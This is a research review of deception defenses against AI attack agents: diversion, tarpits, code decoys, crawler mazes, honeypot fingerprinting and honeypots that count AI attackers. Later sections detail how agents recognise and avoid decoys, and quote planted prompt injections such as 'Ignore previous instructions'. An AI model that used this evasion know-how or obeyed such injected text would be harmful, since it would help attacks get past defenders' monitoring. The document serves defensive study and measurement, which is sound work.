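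None of the studies shows that diverting an attacker works better than blocking it. If Roh and colleagues had kept the same lures and rules but refused every request from a confirmed attacker, only requests sent before confirmation would have reached the real application, as in the experiment. The number of break-ins should therefore have been about the same, with no need to build and run a copy.

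Diversion could protect an application better than blocking if a blocked attacker notices and comes back from another address, while a diverted one believes it has succeeded and leaves. The experiment couldn't test this because the router treated everything from the attacker's connection as one client. A proper comparison would let the attacker change addresses and use the same detection rules with three responses: blocking, diverting, and raising an alarm without interfering. Unlike blocking, diversion also produces intelligence and false reports, but these benefits are separate from protecting the application.

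The samples are small. Roh and colleagues kept one run per task, and most of the other studies made three to five attempts under each condition. With the basic defense in place, ARTEX broke into none of the 30 tasks that it had compromised without a defense and that had a valid defended run. Its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 12%. For Ghifiardi's 20 baited sessions, the limit is 16%. Even a much lower rate would matter against automated attackers, because an operator who made fifty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once.

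Many of the attackers were also weak. Ghifiardi's models were small enough to run on a personal computer. Two of the four models in the main AgentSnare test, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3, exploited only 3 and 2 of the 15 undefended applications, so almost all the evidence for that system comes from the other two. Wang and colleagues list prices for newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as possible engines for a decoy, but didn't use them as attackers. The agents that did best against the defenses were mostly the more capable ones. Claude-based agents lost one success in 17 to AgentTrap, and Opus 4.8 was the only attacker to get past the router.

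## Laboratory tests of wasting an attacking agent's time and money

LaBrea held a worm's connection open, which used little more than some of the infected machine's memory. A tarpit built for an attack agent can also use up tokens, space in the model's context and the agent's allotted tool calls.

How much an agent loses depends on when it gives up. It loses almost nothing if it leaves after two requests, however long the trap could have continued, but if it never leaves, it loses the rest of its budget, including whatever it would have spent on the real target. According to *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), the paper on Mantis, agents became easier to manipulate once they had made some progress, such as breaking into a decoy. A trap that lets the agent succeed at something first may therefore hold it longer.

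Agents also waste time when no traps are present. Ghifiardi's first test had only one session without decoys, and in it the agent found the real key but kept requesting the wrong export pages until its three minutes ran out. Researchers therefore need many undefended runs for comparison before they can attribute wasted time to a trap.

An agent without a spending limit can waste a lot of money. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) reports on the study *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which attackers drew legitimate agents into long chains of tool calls and raised the cost of a query up to 658-fold. But the agents in that study still completed their tasks, so an attacker whose agent fell into a similar trap might pay far more and still get the data.

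### Tracebit's traps in a cloud network

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 test attacks on imitation company networks in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Seven models each started with a low-privilege account and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. The control networks already contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit added nine traps, one at a time and then all together, and made about ten runs for each model and setup. Tracebit is turning these traps into products, so it benefits from good results.

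One trap, "staged encryption," draws the agent into genuine code-breaking work. A slow recovery service makes it wait and retry. A fake penetration-testing report labels real targets as canaries so that the agent avoids them. "Grandstanding" is meant to persuade the agent to reveal its access and intentions, which gives the defender intelligence rather than time. The traps follow fixed rules, so the defender doesn't pay for tokens during an attack.

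| Traps | Attacking models | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged encryption | GLM 5.3 | Time to first objective | 4.0 minutes | 31.2 minutes |
| Fake report | GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek | Runs that reached an objective | 39 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| All nine | The same four | Runs that reached an objective | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All nine | Astra | Model cost per run | $5.55 | $21.77 |
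| All nine | Astra | Objectives per run | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| All nine | All seven | Objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |

Staged encryption made GLM almost eight times slower, but GLM still reached an objective in all ten runs. Some agents treated the fake report as real and stopped early, which protected the targets but probably saved the agents' operators money. The report alone accounts for almost all of the effect on the four models in the table, so the other eight traps could add very little for those models.

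Astra, an OpenAI model, reached objectives sooner with the report than without it, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*. This is possibly because the report names real targets, so an agent that distrusts the labels gets a list of places to attack.

Other traps held some agents for a long time. One decoy interface served 825 pages to GLM, repeating the same six fragments. In a trap called HTTP parser pressure, GLM wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." The same trap kept GPT-5.6 Cyber from reaching any objective in six of ten runs.

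With all nine traps in place, 13 of 70 runs reached an objective, compared with 70 of 71 control runs. Eight of the 13 were Astra's, three were Opus's and two were GLM's. Astra succeeded in every control run, but its drop to eight in ten with the traps could easily be chance. The test therefore doesn't show that the traps can stop the most successful attacker from reaching an objective, though they roughly halved the number of objectives it completed.

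Tracebit also reports that the model cost per objective achieved rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, for the six models with complete cost records. Most of that increase comes from agents achieving fewer objectives. The published averages imply that a run cost roughly $3.30 without the traps and $8.30 with them, about 2.5 times as much.

### Checking Tracebit's measurements

The time to the first objective leaves out runs that never reached one, so it can understate the delay. Total running time can overstate it, because it includes work that an agent does after reaching an objective. Astra ran for 81 minutes instead of 9, but the traps didn't protect the network for all of that time. The number of runs that reached an objective within five minutes is a more useful measure. Of the 71 control runs, 41 did, compared with none of the 70 runs with all nine traps.

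Tracebit excludes refusals, blocks by the model's provider and technical failures rather than counting them as successes for the defense. It is less clear whether Tracebit counted every successful attack. Tracebit says in its November account of the test range that its scoring code missed some completed attacks, that agents spotted the fake AWS, and that some found footholds from earlier runs. Each run now starts in a fresh environment. Missed successes would exaggerate the traps' effect if the traps pushed agents onto unusual routes that the code didn't recognize. Outside researchers could check this by rescoring the recorded runs.

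The two-hour limit also favors the defender, since an agent with more time might have escaped the traps. Tracebit calls itself "naturally biased" and acknowledges that more capable models were harder to deceive. It also expects models to learn about its research from their training data soon.

A fake report could also mislead the defender's own employees or maintenance agents, who might leave a real database unprotected because they think it is a decoy.

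### Flaws that take effort to rule out

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, which introduced RedHerring, begins with 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched source code for flaws. In an average run, the model made 32 guesses and began checking 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of these checks. Checking a guess used 11 times as much of the budget as forming one, and checks used 74% of the budget overall. A believable false flaw can therefore use up effort that the agent needed for a real one.

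RedHerring builds each false flaw from two parts. The first is a path from user input to a dangerous operation, modeled on a flaw in real software. The second is a condition that blocks this path and that no input can satisfy. For example, the defender picks two large primes $p$ and $q$, publishes their product $N$ and a number $A$, and lets the program reach the dangerous operation only if the input $x$ satisfies

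$$x^2 \equiv A \pmod{N}$$

This means that $x^2$ and $A$ leave the same remainder when divided by $N$. The defender chooses $A$ so that no square leaves the same remainder as $A$ when divided by $p$, and likewise for $q$. The equation then has no solution, which anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can confirm quickly. $A$ also passes the Jacobi symbol test, a quick standard check that would otherwise reveal the decoy. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell from $N$ and $A$ alone whether the equation has a solution, so an agent can keep trying inputs indefinitely without triggering the flaw or proving that it is fake.

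Five models searched for flaws in 70 codebases from 33 open-source projects, with and without five decoys in each. They had up to three hours and 300 rounds per codebase, and a server confirmed each real flaw by running the agent's input and checking for a crash. With the decoys, the models found 39% (GLM-5.3) to 60% (Qwen3.8-Flash) fewer real flaws. They used 31% to 52% of their output tokens on decoys, and the models that used the most on decoys also had the largest drops in real flaws found.

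Wasting the agent's tokens did not by itself protect the code. The researchers also tested two weakened decoys and a version with plain harmless code. The harmless code absorbed more tokens than either weakened decoy but protected the real flaws least of the three, because the agent read it and saw nothing to check.

Recognizing possible decoys helped the agents only partly. Qwen3.8-Flash identified one decoy in the libxml2 software library as a possible red herring, but it returned to it repeatedly and submitted five inputs, none of which caused a confirmed crash. When the prompt warned the model about decoys, it still spent about 30% of its output on them. The warning also reduced the number of flaws it found in code without decoys, presumably because it began to treat real flaws as possible decoys.

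The experiment set the same budget for both versions of each codebase, but a real attacker can spend more. If decoys take 40% of an agent's effort, a budget about 1.7 times as large would leave as much effort for real flaws as there was without decoys. An agent searching the altered code also had no access to the original. Old releases of an open-source project are usually public, so an attacker could search a release that predates the decoys, or compare it with the altered version to find them.

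Preparing the decoys for all 70 codebases took 30 hours, and adding five to a codebase took another 69 minutes on average. The source code grew by 14%, and the programs ran less than 1% slower. The decoys would also slow down outside researchers who use the same kind of agent to find and report flaws, an effect these figures don't include.

### Mazes for web crawlers

Website owners have built endless traps for crawlers that collect text to train AI models. Many sites don't want these crawlers, but most of them aren't attackers. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, a pseudonymous programmer released one such trap, Nepenthes, in January 2025. It generates pages of random links that lead only to more of its own pages. The programmer began planning it after Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times, according to Ars Technica's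 *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*.

Nepenthes replies slowly and fills its pages with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tend to follow one another in a sample text. *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025) describes a deployment that used Homer's *Iliad* as the sample. The operator disallowed the whole site in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, so the tarpit caught only crawlers that ignored the file.

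Other mazes serve pages without a delay. With iocaine, a proxy server sends AI crawlers to generated garbage and everyone else to the real site. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a maze called AI Labyrinth. According to *Scraping the Web?*, Cloudflare has a language model write factual science pages in advance, stores them, and adds links to them that human visitors can't see. Instructions in the page keep search engines from following these links.

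Cloudflare built the maze because blocking a crawler alerts its owner, who then changes tactics, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*. Cloudflare still blocks some crawlers, and Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear describe in *Content Independence Day, one year on* how it made blocking the default for AI training crawlers on new domains.

*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Silvers built a fictitious company's website with tens of billions of possible pages. The server turns each page's address into a starting value for a random number generator, which selects from lists of prepared text. The same address always produces the same page, so the server doesn't have to store the pages, and each reply takes about 10 milliseconds.

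In five months the site answered a billion requests for 969 million different addresses. Alibaba's Qwen crawler made 248 million requests, OpenAI's GPTBot 151 million and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million. Several large crawlers kept downloading pages that led nowhere, but Silvers deliberately didn't slow or block them, so these figures aren't evidence that they broke any rules.

Alibaba's crawler posed as an ordinary Chrome browser arriving from Google, which was the clearest sign of evasion. This disguise would defeat a proxy that recognizes crawlers by the name they give, though the traffic still peaked exactly on the hour. Silvers's data can't show whether mazes and blocks prompted the disguise.

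Serving these pages also uses the defender's computing power and bandwidth. Traffic peaked at about 1,500 requests a second, and Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed the server at one point. One logged reply was 23 kilobytes. If that is typical, the site sent out about 23 terabytes in total. Silvers relied on donated computing and network capacity.

A defender could use the same page generator against attack agents. It needs no language model, and its pages stay consistent if the agent returns. However, attack agents are probably less persistent than the crawlers. A crawler can download a page and follow its links without a language model reading the text, so a useless page costs its operator very little. An agent's operator pays for a model to read each page, but the agent can also notice that the pages lead nowhere and leave.

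### What one attack costs each side

The nine traps together raised Astra's model bill by $16.22 per run. The defender uses no tokens, so its main cost is setting up and maintaining the traps. If that takes one hour of staff time at an assumed $100, the attacker's extra spending exceeds the defender's after seven runs. A decoy that uses a language model would also be cheap to run. The one that Cantelli-Forti and colleagues built costs a few cents per session. But an hourly wage understates the burden on defenders if, as Zeltser argues, they are mainly short of attention.

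The traps look much weaker when one compares the extra cost with the value of the target. Astra still completed 1.1 objectives per run, at about $20 each, so the attack is profitable if the average objective is worth more than that. An extra $16 would make low-margin attacks unprofitable, such as the smart-contract test that CryptoSlate reported. But Trail of Bits discusses the theft of $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. At $21.77 per run, an attacker seeking that amount would break even if one run in 290 million succeeded.

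Tracebit considers keeping agents from their objectives more important than wasting attackers' money, because some attackers have plenty of money and can run many attempts in parallel. Delay can still help if it gives the defender time to act. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarizes an earlier Tracebit benchmark of 951 runs, in which agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights and canaries gave a median warning of 8 minutes. Staged encryption delayed GLM by another 27 minutes, which could be enough for a person to read the alert and revoke the stolen account. A system that automatically revokes accounts within seconds would gain much less from the delay.

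## Attackers that look for honeypots

A decoy can delay or divert attackers only until they recognize it, and attackers have checked for decoys for more than twenty years. Spammers used to hide behind proxy servers (machines that pass on other people's traffic), some of which were honeypots. Bridges and colleagues describe Honeypot Hunter, a 2004 program that tried to connect back to the spammer's machine through each proxy. If the proxy reported success but no connection arrived, it was a honeypot. This check is hard to defeat because the owner of a honeypot can imitate a spam relay but does not want to deliver spam.

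### How imitations give themselves away

Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, tested nine honeypots that imitated SSH (used for remote login), Telnet (an older, unencrypted equivalent) or web servers. Many of their developers had relied on general-purpose programming libraries to handle connections. These libraries largely follow the published standards, but real server software behaves differently wherever the standards leave a choice. Vetterl and Clayton found the differences automatically:

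1. They generated huge numbers of slightly unusual messages, about 11 million for SSH alone.
2. They sent the messages to real servers and honeypots in the laboratory and measured how similar the replies were.
3. For each protocol, they picked the message that produced the most distinctive replies.
4. They sent it to the servers that answered an internet-wide scan.

The scans found 7,605 honeypots at 6,125 addresses. For SSH, one message per server distinguished honeypots from similar-looking servers with an error rate of 1.8%. There is no public list of honeypots to check this against, so Vetterl and Clayton treated exact matches, after removing random content, as ground truth. The message worked before login, so even very realistic files behind the login prompt would not have prevented detection.

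Many operators had neglected their honeypots. Of the SSH honeypots, 27% had gone 31 months without an update. Among those running Kippo, an older program, 72% were still vulnerable to a detection method published 44 months earlier. Some operators had put the same cryptographic key on several honeypots. Each server should have its own key, so an attacker who identified one of these honeypots could recognize the others. For *Counting Outdated Honeypots* (2019), Vetterl, Clayton and Walden scanned repeatedly over a year and again found thousands of honeypots running Kippo and its successor, Cowrie.

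Updates would have solved only part of the problem. The libraries differ from real servers in thousands of small ways, so fixing one difference leaves many others for an attacker to detect.

Decoys are now common enough in some places that attackers have reason to check for them. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) examined about 150,000 internet addresses that appeared to belong to industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, water supplies and factories. They classified 15% as likely honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025, based on known signatures, the network hosting each address and the number of open ports. For some protocols the share reached 92%. A third of these classifications were low-confidence, and excluding them gives a range of roughly 10% to 17%. Both ranges are far below the 95% at which, according to the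 deterrence formula, an attacker with nothing to lose would give up.

### Giving an agent the known signs

An operator can copy these signs from published research into an agent's instructions, so the agent doesn't have to discover them. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis built an attack agent to measure how much this helps. The agent attacked various combinations of three open-source honeypots: Cowrie, Conpot (which imitates industrial controllers) and GasPot (which imitates fuel-tank gauges). Some combinations used a real SSH server in place of Cowrie. The agent ran on each of three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The experiment also tested two existing agents for comparison and produced 1,544 attack reports in total.

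Two versions of the agent had the same tools. The first received only the raw results of its probes. The second also received a list of the known honeypot signs in those results and a rule for interpreting them. The first version correctly identified 19% of the honeypots, and the second identified 97%.

| Imitated service | Identified without the signs | Identified with the signs |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | 68% | 98% |
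| Controller's web page | 38% | Over 99% |
| Two industrial control protocols | 1% | 95% |
| Fuel-tank gauge | 2% | 99% |

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that the models already had the evidence and needed help interpreting it. That fits the pattern in the table, because models have probably read far more about SSH than about industrial protocols. But the informed version had an easy task, because ordinary software had already picked out the signs and the list of signs covered exactly the three honeypots in the experiment. The 97% result therefore shows that a model can apply a published description of a decoy, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can recognize a decoy that nobody has described.

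The informed version mistook the real SSH server for a honeypot in 1 of 142 verdicts (0.7%), compared with 7 of 142 for the uninformed version, so the instructions did not simply make it suspicious of every SSH server. The experiment can't rule out that kind of blanket suspicion for industrial services, because it included no real industrial device. An agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored perfectly on them.

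If both rates held for industrial devices, decoys would divert far fewer attacks. Among 1,000 devices, 200 of them decoys, an informed agent would skip 194 decoys and about six real devices. It would attack the other 800, only six of which would be decoys.

PentestGPT, one of the comparison agents, failed to examine 626 of 1,008 honeypots properly. Its general-purpose tools could open a connection but could not use the industrial protocols, so the honeypot kept waiting for a valid message. With one model, its runs averaged almost two and a half hours, compared with about five minutes for the uninformed Rouxii agent. The honeypots delayed PentestGPT as a very effective tarpit would, though a real controller might well have stalled it in the same way.

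Cordeiro and colleagues also showed that attackers can disable some honeypots they have identified, or feed them false data.

### Spending less on suspicious machines

An attacker can benefit from suspicion without being certain. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues gave an agent a fixed budget for model fees and 20 machines to attack, of which eight were honeypots. The agent worked as follows:

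1. A local program probed each machine and rejected those that closely resembled known honeypots.
2. The agent ranked the remaining machines by a score and attacked the highest.
3. After breaking in, it checked whether commands behaved as on a working computer and whether the machine could send data to a server that the attacker controlled.
4. If the machine failed this check, the agent abandoned it and went back to the ranking.

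The score is

$$s = bV - (1-b)P - \mu c$$

where $b$ measures how genuine the machine looks, $V$ is the severity of its known flaw and $P$ is a penalty for entering a honeypot. The last term lowers the score as the agent spends more money $c$ on the machine, and $\mu$ rises when the agent is spending too fast. With the paper's penalty of 0.438, and before any spending, a machine with $b = 0.9$ and a moderate flaw ($V = 0.6$) scores about 0.50. A more suspicious machine with $b = 0.55$ and a severe flaw ($V = 0.9$) scores only 0.30, so the agent tries the first one.

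With $5 to spend, the agent confirmed an average of 3.66 real machines per run. An agent that split its budget evenly confirmed 3.00, and one that chose targets at random confirmed 2.33. With $1, all three averaged 0.33. Each average covers only three runs, so the totals at $5 were 11, 9 and 7 machines. The agent ran on o3-mini, an old model that could break into at most four of the twelve real machines.

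Neither comparison isolates the value of suspicion, since the other agents also chose targets differently. The even-split agent even moved on once it had identified a machine as real or fake. A better comparison is the same agent with one part removed:

| Version, with a $5 budget | Real machines confirmed per run | Spent on honeypots per run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.66 | $0.18 |
| Without suspicion before entry | 3.33 | $0.61 |
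| Without the check after entry | 2.66 | $0.31 |
| Without the spending term | 0.33 | $0.00 |

When the agent ignored suspicion before entry, it wasted more than three times as much money on honeypots but confirmed only one fewer machine in three runs. The spending term mattered far more, because without it the agent kept working on the same machine and ran out of money. A rule to move on when an attack becomes expensive also helps against real machines that the agent can't break into, so attackers have good reason to adopt it even if they never think about honeypots.

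The check after entry distinguished all eight honeypots from eight real machines, but this was easy because Xie and colleagues had configured the honeypots to block connections to the attacker's server and the real machines to allow them. Many companies also restrict outgoing traffic from real servers, so an agent using this check would abandon those servers after breaking in. This gives defenders another reason to restrict outgoing traffic.

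### Decoys that generate their replies

Bridges and colleagues sort the ways of spotting a honeypot into four kinds and consider how much replies written by a language model help with each.

| What gives the decoy away | What generated replies improve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Contents and setup | Varied, believable files and settings | Open ports and low-level network behavior |
| Replies and timing | Answers that fit the command | The speed and live updates of a real system |
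| Missing functions | Believable success messages | No real downloads, programs or outgoing traffic |
| Several signs together | Fixed signatures stop working | Combined signs still increase confidence |

Honeypot Hunter's old check would still work on decoys generated by a model, because the model can write that a connection succeeded but can't open the connection. Generated decoys also have trouble with long compound commands and with interactive programs such as text editors. Using a model adds new weaknesses, since an attacker can flood it with requests to run up the defender's bill or use prompt injection against it. Designers therefore put ordinary software in front of the model to filter requests.

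*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested generated decoys against hacking agents, the attackers that Bridges and colleagues thought such decoys suited best. Five inexpensive models imitated 16 web applications from written specifications. Four agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacked the imitations. The agents knew that they might be facing a honeypot and could report it and leave, but they received no list of known signs of one.

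The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the generated decoys and 30.7 to simple rule-based ones. They identified most of the rule-based decoys but only 24% of the generated ones. Gemini CLI, an off-the-shelf agent from Google, was the main exception. It often flagged generated decoys, but it flagged real applications nearly as often, so its flags were of little use to an attacker. Running the decoy also cost less than running the agent in most pairings, by a factor of 3.5 on average.

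Agents that suspected a honeypot most often cited inconsistencies, such as a reply that contradicted an earlier one, but they also repeatedly cited slow replies. The median reply took between 3 and 14 seconds, depending on the decoy's model. At that rate, 78 requests sent one after another take about 4 to 18 minutes, so slow replies delay the attacker but also raise suspicion. The deliberate pauses that Roh and colleagues added could raise suspicion too.

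Faster decoys were not necessarily more convincing. Against Gemini CLI, a decoy based on Gemini 3 Flash answered in 2.5 seconds, and the agent identified it as a decoy 38% of the time. One based on DiffusionGemma, which ran on the researchers' own hardware, answered in 0.6 seconds and was identified 50% of the time. Reusing stored replies cut the response time to 0.2 seconds but raised detection to 79%, presumably because a reply from an earlier session can contradict what the agent has just done. Gemini CLI's many false alarms make the exact percentages unreliable, but it faced the same applications each time, so the differences are still informative. Stored replies need to come from a record of the current session, as in AgentSnare.

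Attackers also detected the decoy more often when it had instructions to do more than imitate the application. When Vero and colleagues told it to persuade the attacker that the application was secure, the average interaction grew to 102 requests, but the detection rate rose from 24% to 45%. Telling it to try prompt injection raised the detection rate to 50% and shortened the average interaction to 49 requests. The decoy also sometimes put injected instructions in replies to harmless requests. A decoy that mainly collects intelligence should therefore probably just imitate the application.

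These results support using generated decoys against capable agents that know decoys exist. However, the experiment covered only web applications, and both sides had the application's specification. The agents also had no list of signs typical of generated decoys, and providing such a list changed the outcome in *Rouxii*.

### Real software and unpublished designs

The most direct way to remove protocol differences is to use the same code as the real service. Vetterl and Clayton recommend this as the only lasting fix, and they modified a real SSH server to put in front of Cowrie. The real server's code then answers an attacker's unusual messages, but Cowrie still imitates everything after login. Roh and colleagues go further by using copied applications, so the attacker's exploit runs against real application code.

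A honeypot that runs a real system still has to contain the attacker, who can notice if outgoing connections are blocked. The block is less revealing if the defender's real servers have the same restrictions, but some of those servers need outside connections to work. The honeypot may also look unused because no customers place orders and its files show no recent work. The defender can generate this activity, but doing so takes more upkeep and creates more chances for inconsistencies.

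Varying the design addresses a separate problem. A published honeypot with default settings shows every attacker the same signs, so one published test exposes every installation. Research surveyed by Bridges and colleagues found that changing Cowrie's files, banners and network settings made it considerably harder to detect. An unpublished design should also weaken the approach in *Rouxii*, because the honeypot's signs would no longer match those the agent looks for, but nobody has yet tested that agent on a honeypot missing from its list. Changing the visible settings does not remove the differences in the underlying library, so varied contents work best on real server software.

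Defenders have usually adapted more slowly than attackers. An attacker adds a new sign of a honeypot to an agent's instructions once, and every copy can use it immediately. Each defender has to update their own decoys, and many failed to do so even when the fix was years old. Attackers can also automate the search for new signs. Beekeeper, a research system that Bridges and colleagues describe, uses a language model to find unrealistic behavior in honeypots. But it was built to improve honeypots, and defenders can run such a tool against a decoy before an attacker sees it.

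The history of spam suggests that attackers adapt only as far as it benefits them. The maintainers of MTPot, one of the honeypots in *Bitter Harvest*, were not very worried about its flaws because they had built it to catch Mirai, malware that hijacks internet-connected devices, and Mirai did not check for honeypots. If an agent needs extra model calls to check, it uses more compute than fixed malware would, but a local program like the one Xie and colleagues used can do most of the checking with very little compute.

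Inside a company's network, an attacker may recognize a decoy too late, because testing it can set off the alarm. Vetterl and Clayton's test messages left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' own logs, but a separate network monitor could record them. Alarms triggered by contact with a decoy don't work on the open internet, because scanners contact every address and a single connection means little. Fingerprinting is therefore a bigger threat to delaying attackers, diverting them and gathering intelligence on them than to detecting them inside a network. Planted passwords and keys are harder to check than honeypots, because the attacker has to use them to find out whether they are real, unless their format or location gives them away.

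### Why agents still attack decoys they recognize

Agents that skip suspected honeypots seem to contradict the questionnaire study, in which models attacked 73% of the time after voicing suspicion of a trap. The studies asked for different things:

| Study | Known signs supplied | Cost of touching a decoy | Instructions after recognizing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hacking the Hackers* | No | None | Mark lines to attack or avoid |
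| *Rouxii* | In one of two versions | None beyond the extra work | Choose whether to avoid or attack it |
| Vero and colleagues | No | Time and model fees | May report it and leave |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes, in a separate program | Part of a fixed budget | Abandon it |

*Rouxii* is the most useful here because its two versions differ only in whether the model received the signs. After the scan, the researchers told both versions that honeypots were present and asked for the next step. The uninformed version proposed attacking 27% of the services it had called honeypots, and the informed version 21%. The signs made the agent far better at recognizing honeypots but only slightly less likely to propose attacking the services it had labeled as such.

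Some of these attacks were deliberate. When the agent identified a honeypot, its instructions could move it to a further stage, where it tested the honeypot's own security. The informed version chose to go ahead with 655 of 663 attacks at that stage. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the agent's rules told it to leave, and it abandoned every honeypot it recognized after entering. An agent that attacks a known decoy may therefore be following its instructions, or may have no reason to stay away. None of these experiments penalized the agent for being caught, for example by ending the run.

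Warnings also affect agents unevenly. In *Rouxii*, the version informed that honeypots were present withdrew 40% of its planned attacks, compared with 23% for the uninformed version, but these withdrawals included attacks on real services. Vero and colleagues found that a warning did not consistently reduce skill. Claude Code exploited 93% of vulnerable real applications without a warning and 99% with one, while Gemini CLI went from 91% to 89%. Those agents had a single application and a clearly defined goal, so they had little reason to look elsewhere. A warning may do more harm to an agent choosing among many targets or possible flaws, as it did in the RedHerring experiment. *AutoHoney* reports that even models that notice they are being tested sometimes take the bait.

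An operator needs only a few lines of instructions to list the signs of a honeypot and tell the agent to leave if it sees them. Defenders should therefore expect agents prepared in this way to take the bait less often than uninstructed models do, especially if the decoy is a well-known design with default settings.

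## Honeypots on the open internet as an early warning of AI attacks

A honeypot on the open internet may record a new kind of attack before that attack does much harm. Its operator has to wait for visitors and then work out whether each one was a script, a person or an AI agent, whereas researchers in a laboratory pick the attacker and know when the attack begins.

A honeypot gives early warning on a single network if its alarm reaches the defender before the intruder does serious damage. For the internet as a whole, the warning is early if the honeypot's operator recognizes a new kind of attack and tells other organizations before it reaches them.

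### Counting AI attackers

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* was an early attempt to count AI attackers. The group put its decoys online in October 2024, and Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe how they work. Each is a modified version of Cowrie that looks like a poorly protected server for remote login. Reworr and Volkov ran them at ten internet addresses in several countries, made sure that search engines popular with hackers listed them, and gave them tempting domain names, including one that resembled an Israeli defense address. They sorted the visitors as follows:

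1. The login banner, some files and the output of common commands contain prompt injections. A simple script ignores them, but an agent may obey.
2. If the visitor obeys, the honeypot asks it to reveal its original instructions.
3. The honeypot measures the time between commands. A visitor that obeys and usually replies within about 1.7 seconds counts as a confirmed agent. A slower one counts only as a potential agent, because a person could have read the text and played along.

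Reworr and Volkov had tuned the test on their own agents, which ran on GPT-4o. Instructions phrased as an important message worked every time on both agent designs. "Ignore previous instructions" worked 82% of the time on one design and 6% on the other. The agents replied in 1.2 seconds on average.

In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. By December 2025, the latest month on Palisade Research's dashboard, the totals had reached 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The rate was about 1.0 potential agents per million interactions in the first three months and 0.7 per million after that. The difference could easily be chance, but it is striking that the rate didn't rise in a year when agents improved so much.

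The dashboard also shows that the 14 attempts came from only seven addresses. Two neighboring addresses account for six of the attempts and a third for four, so there may be six or fewer separate attackers.

Even the confirmed cases are a little uncertain. In the one Reworr and Volkov describe in detail, the visitor obeyed a single planted instruction, never revealed its own instructions, and had a median reply time of 1.72 seconds, right at the threshold. Another visitor also obeyed, but its median was 4.3 seconds and it sometimes paused for more than ten. Reworr and Volkov think this visitor was probably a person.

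### Why the count is so low

AI attackers may simply have been rare. Scripts can guess passwords on remote-login servers for almost nothing, so in 2024 and 2025 criminals had little reason to pay for an agent to do it. But counting interactions makes agents look rarer than they were. The ten busiest addresses on the dashboard together made over 800,000 attempts, and one made 156,368. An agent whose operator pays for every step would be unlikely to make that many. One agent per million interactions could therefore mean far more than one agent per million attackers.

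The test may also have missed agents. If it caught only one in a hundred of those that logged in, there would have been about 1,400 attempts by agents instead of 14, which is still fewer than one in 10,000 interactions. Agents are unlikely to have made up a large share of the interactions unless the test missed practically all of them.

The timing rule is probably now the weaker half of the test. *Say Shibboleth* includes the log of an attack by the model Kimi-K3 in which most of the calls arrived three to nine seconds apart. The 1.7-second rule would have classified the agent as a person, because it was writing paragraphs of text, which takes longer than writing a short command.

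A poor lure is a more serious problem, because any number of agents may never visit the honeypot and so go uncounted. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists the systems in which ARTEX is best at finding flaws, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and neglected old company applications. A lone remote-login server with a weak password is nothing like these. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that they would miss attackers who choose specialized targets, as well as people who use AI for only part of an attack.

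I would give most weight to rarity for late 2024 and to the lure for any later period. The published counts end before ARTEX existed, so they can't show how common AI attackers became in 2026.

### Attacks on AI services

Several newer honeypots imitate AI services and record attacks on AI, which are easy to confuse with attacks by AI. A criminal can break into a company's language model with an ordinary script, and an agent can attack a server that has nothing to do with AI.

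*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy of Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own machine. No model runs behind the decoy. The better of its two versions answers with stock replies and follows simple rules that let it add numbers or repeat a word. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, four copies of the decoy recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

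About 79% of the requests were only for information such as the software version or the available models. About 56,000 others contained a prompt for the model to answer, and more than half of these prompts were arithmetic problems such as 7 times 8. Elzer and colleagues think that such prompts check whether a working model is there and perhaps which one it is. The clearer attacks included attempts to install cryptocurrency miners and read stored cloud passwords. In 27 requests, the attacker tried to change a model's instructions so that it would ask its users for a Bitcoin donation.

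None of this requires an AI attacker. In a few conversations, the visitor offered the model tools for reading and writing files, so somebody may have wanted to run an agent on it. But even if the stolen model was meant to run an agent, a person or an ordinary program could still have carried out the break-in.

Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports on a broader set of decoys, including model servers, agents and the gateways that companies use to reach several models. Attacks began almost immediately. In some cases attackers tried to exploit a flaw within a day of its publication. Others connected ready-made hacking agents to the decoy model servers, hoping to run the agents at someone else's expense, and one of these agents targeted a live website.

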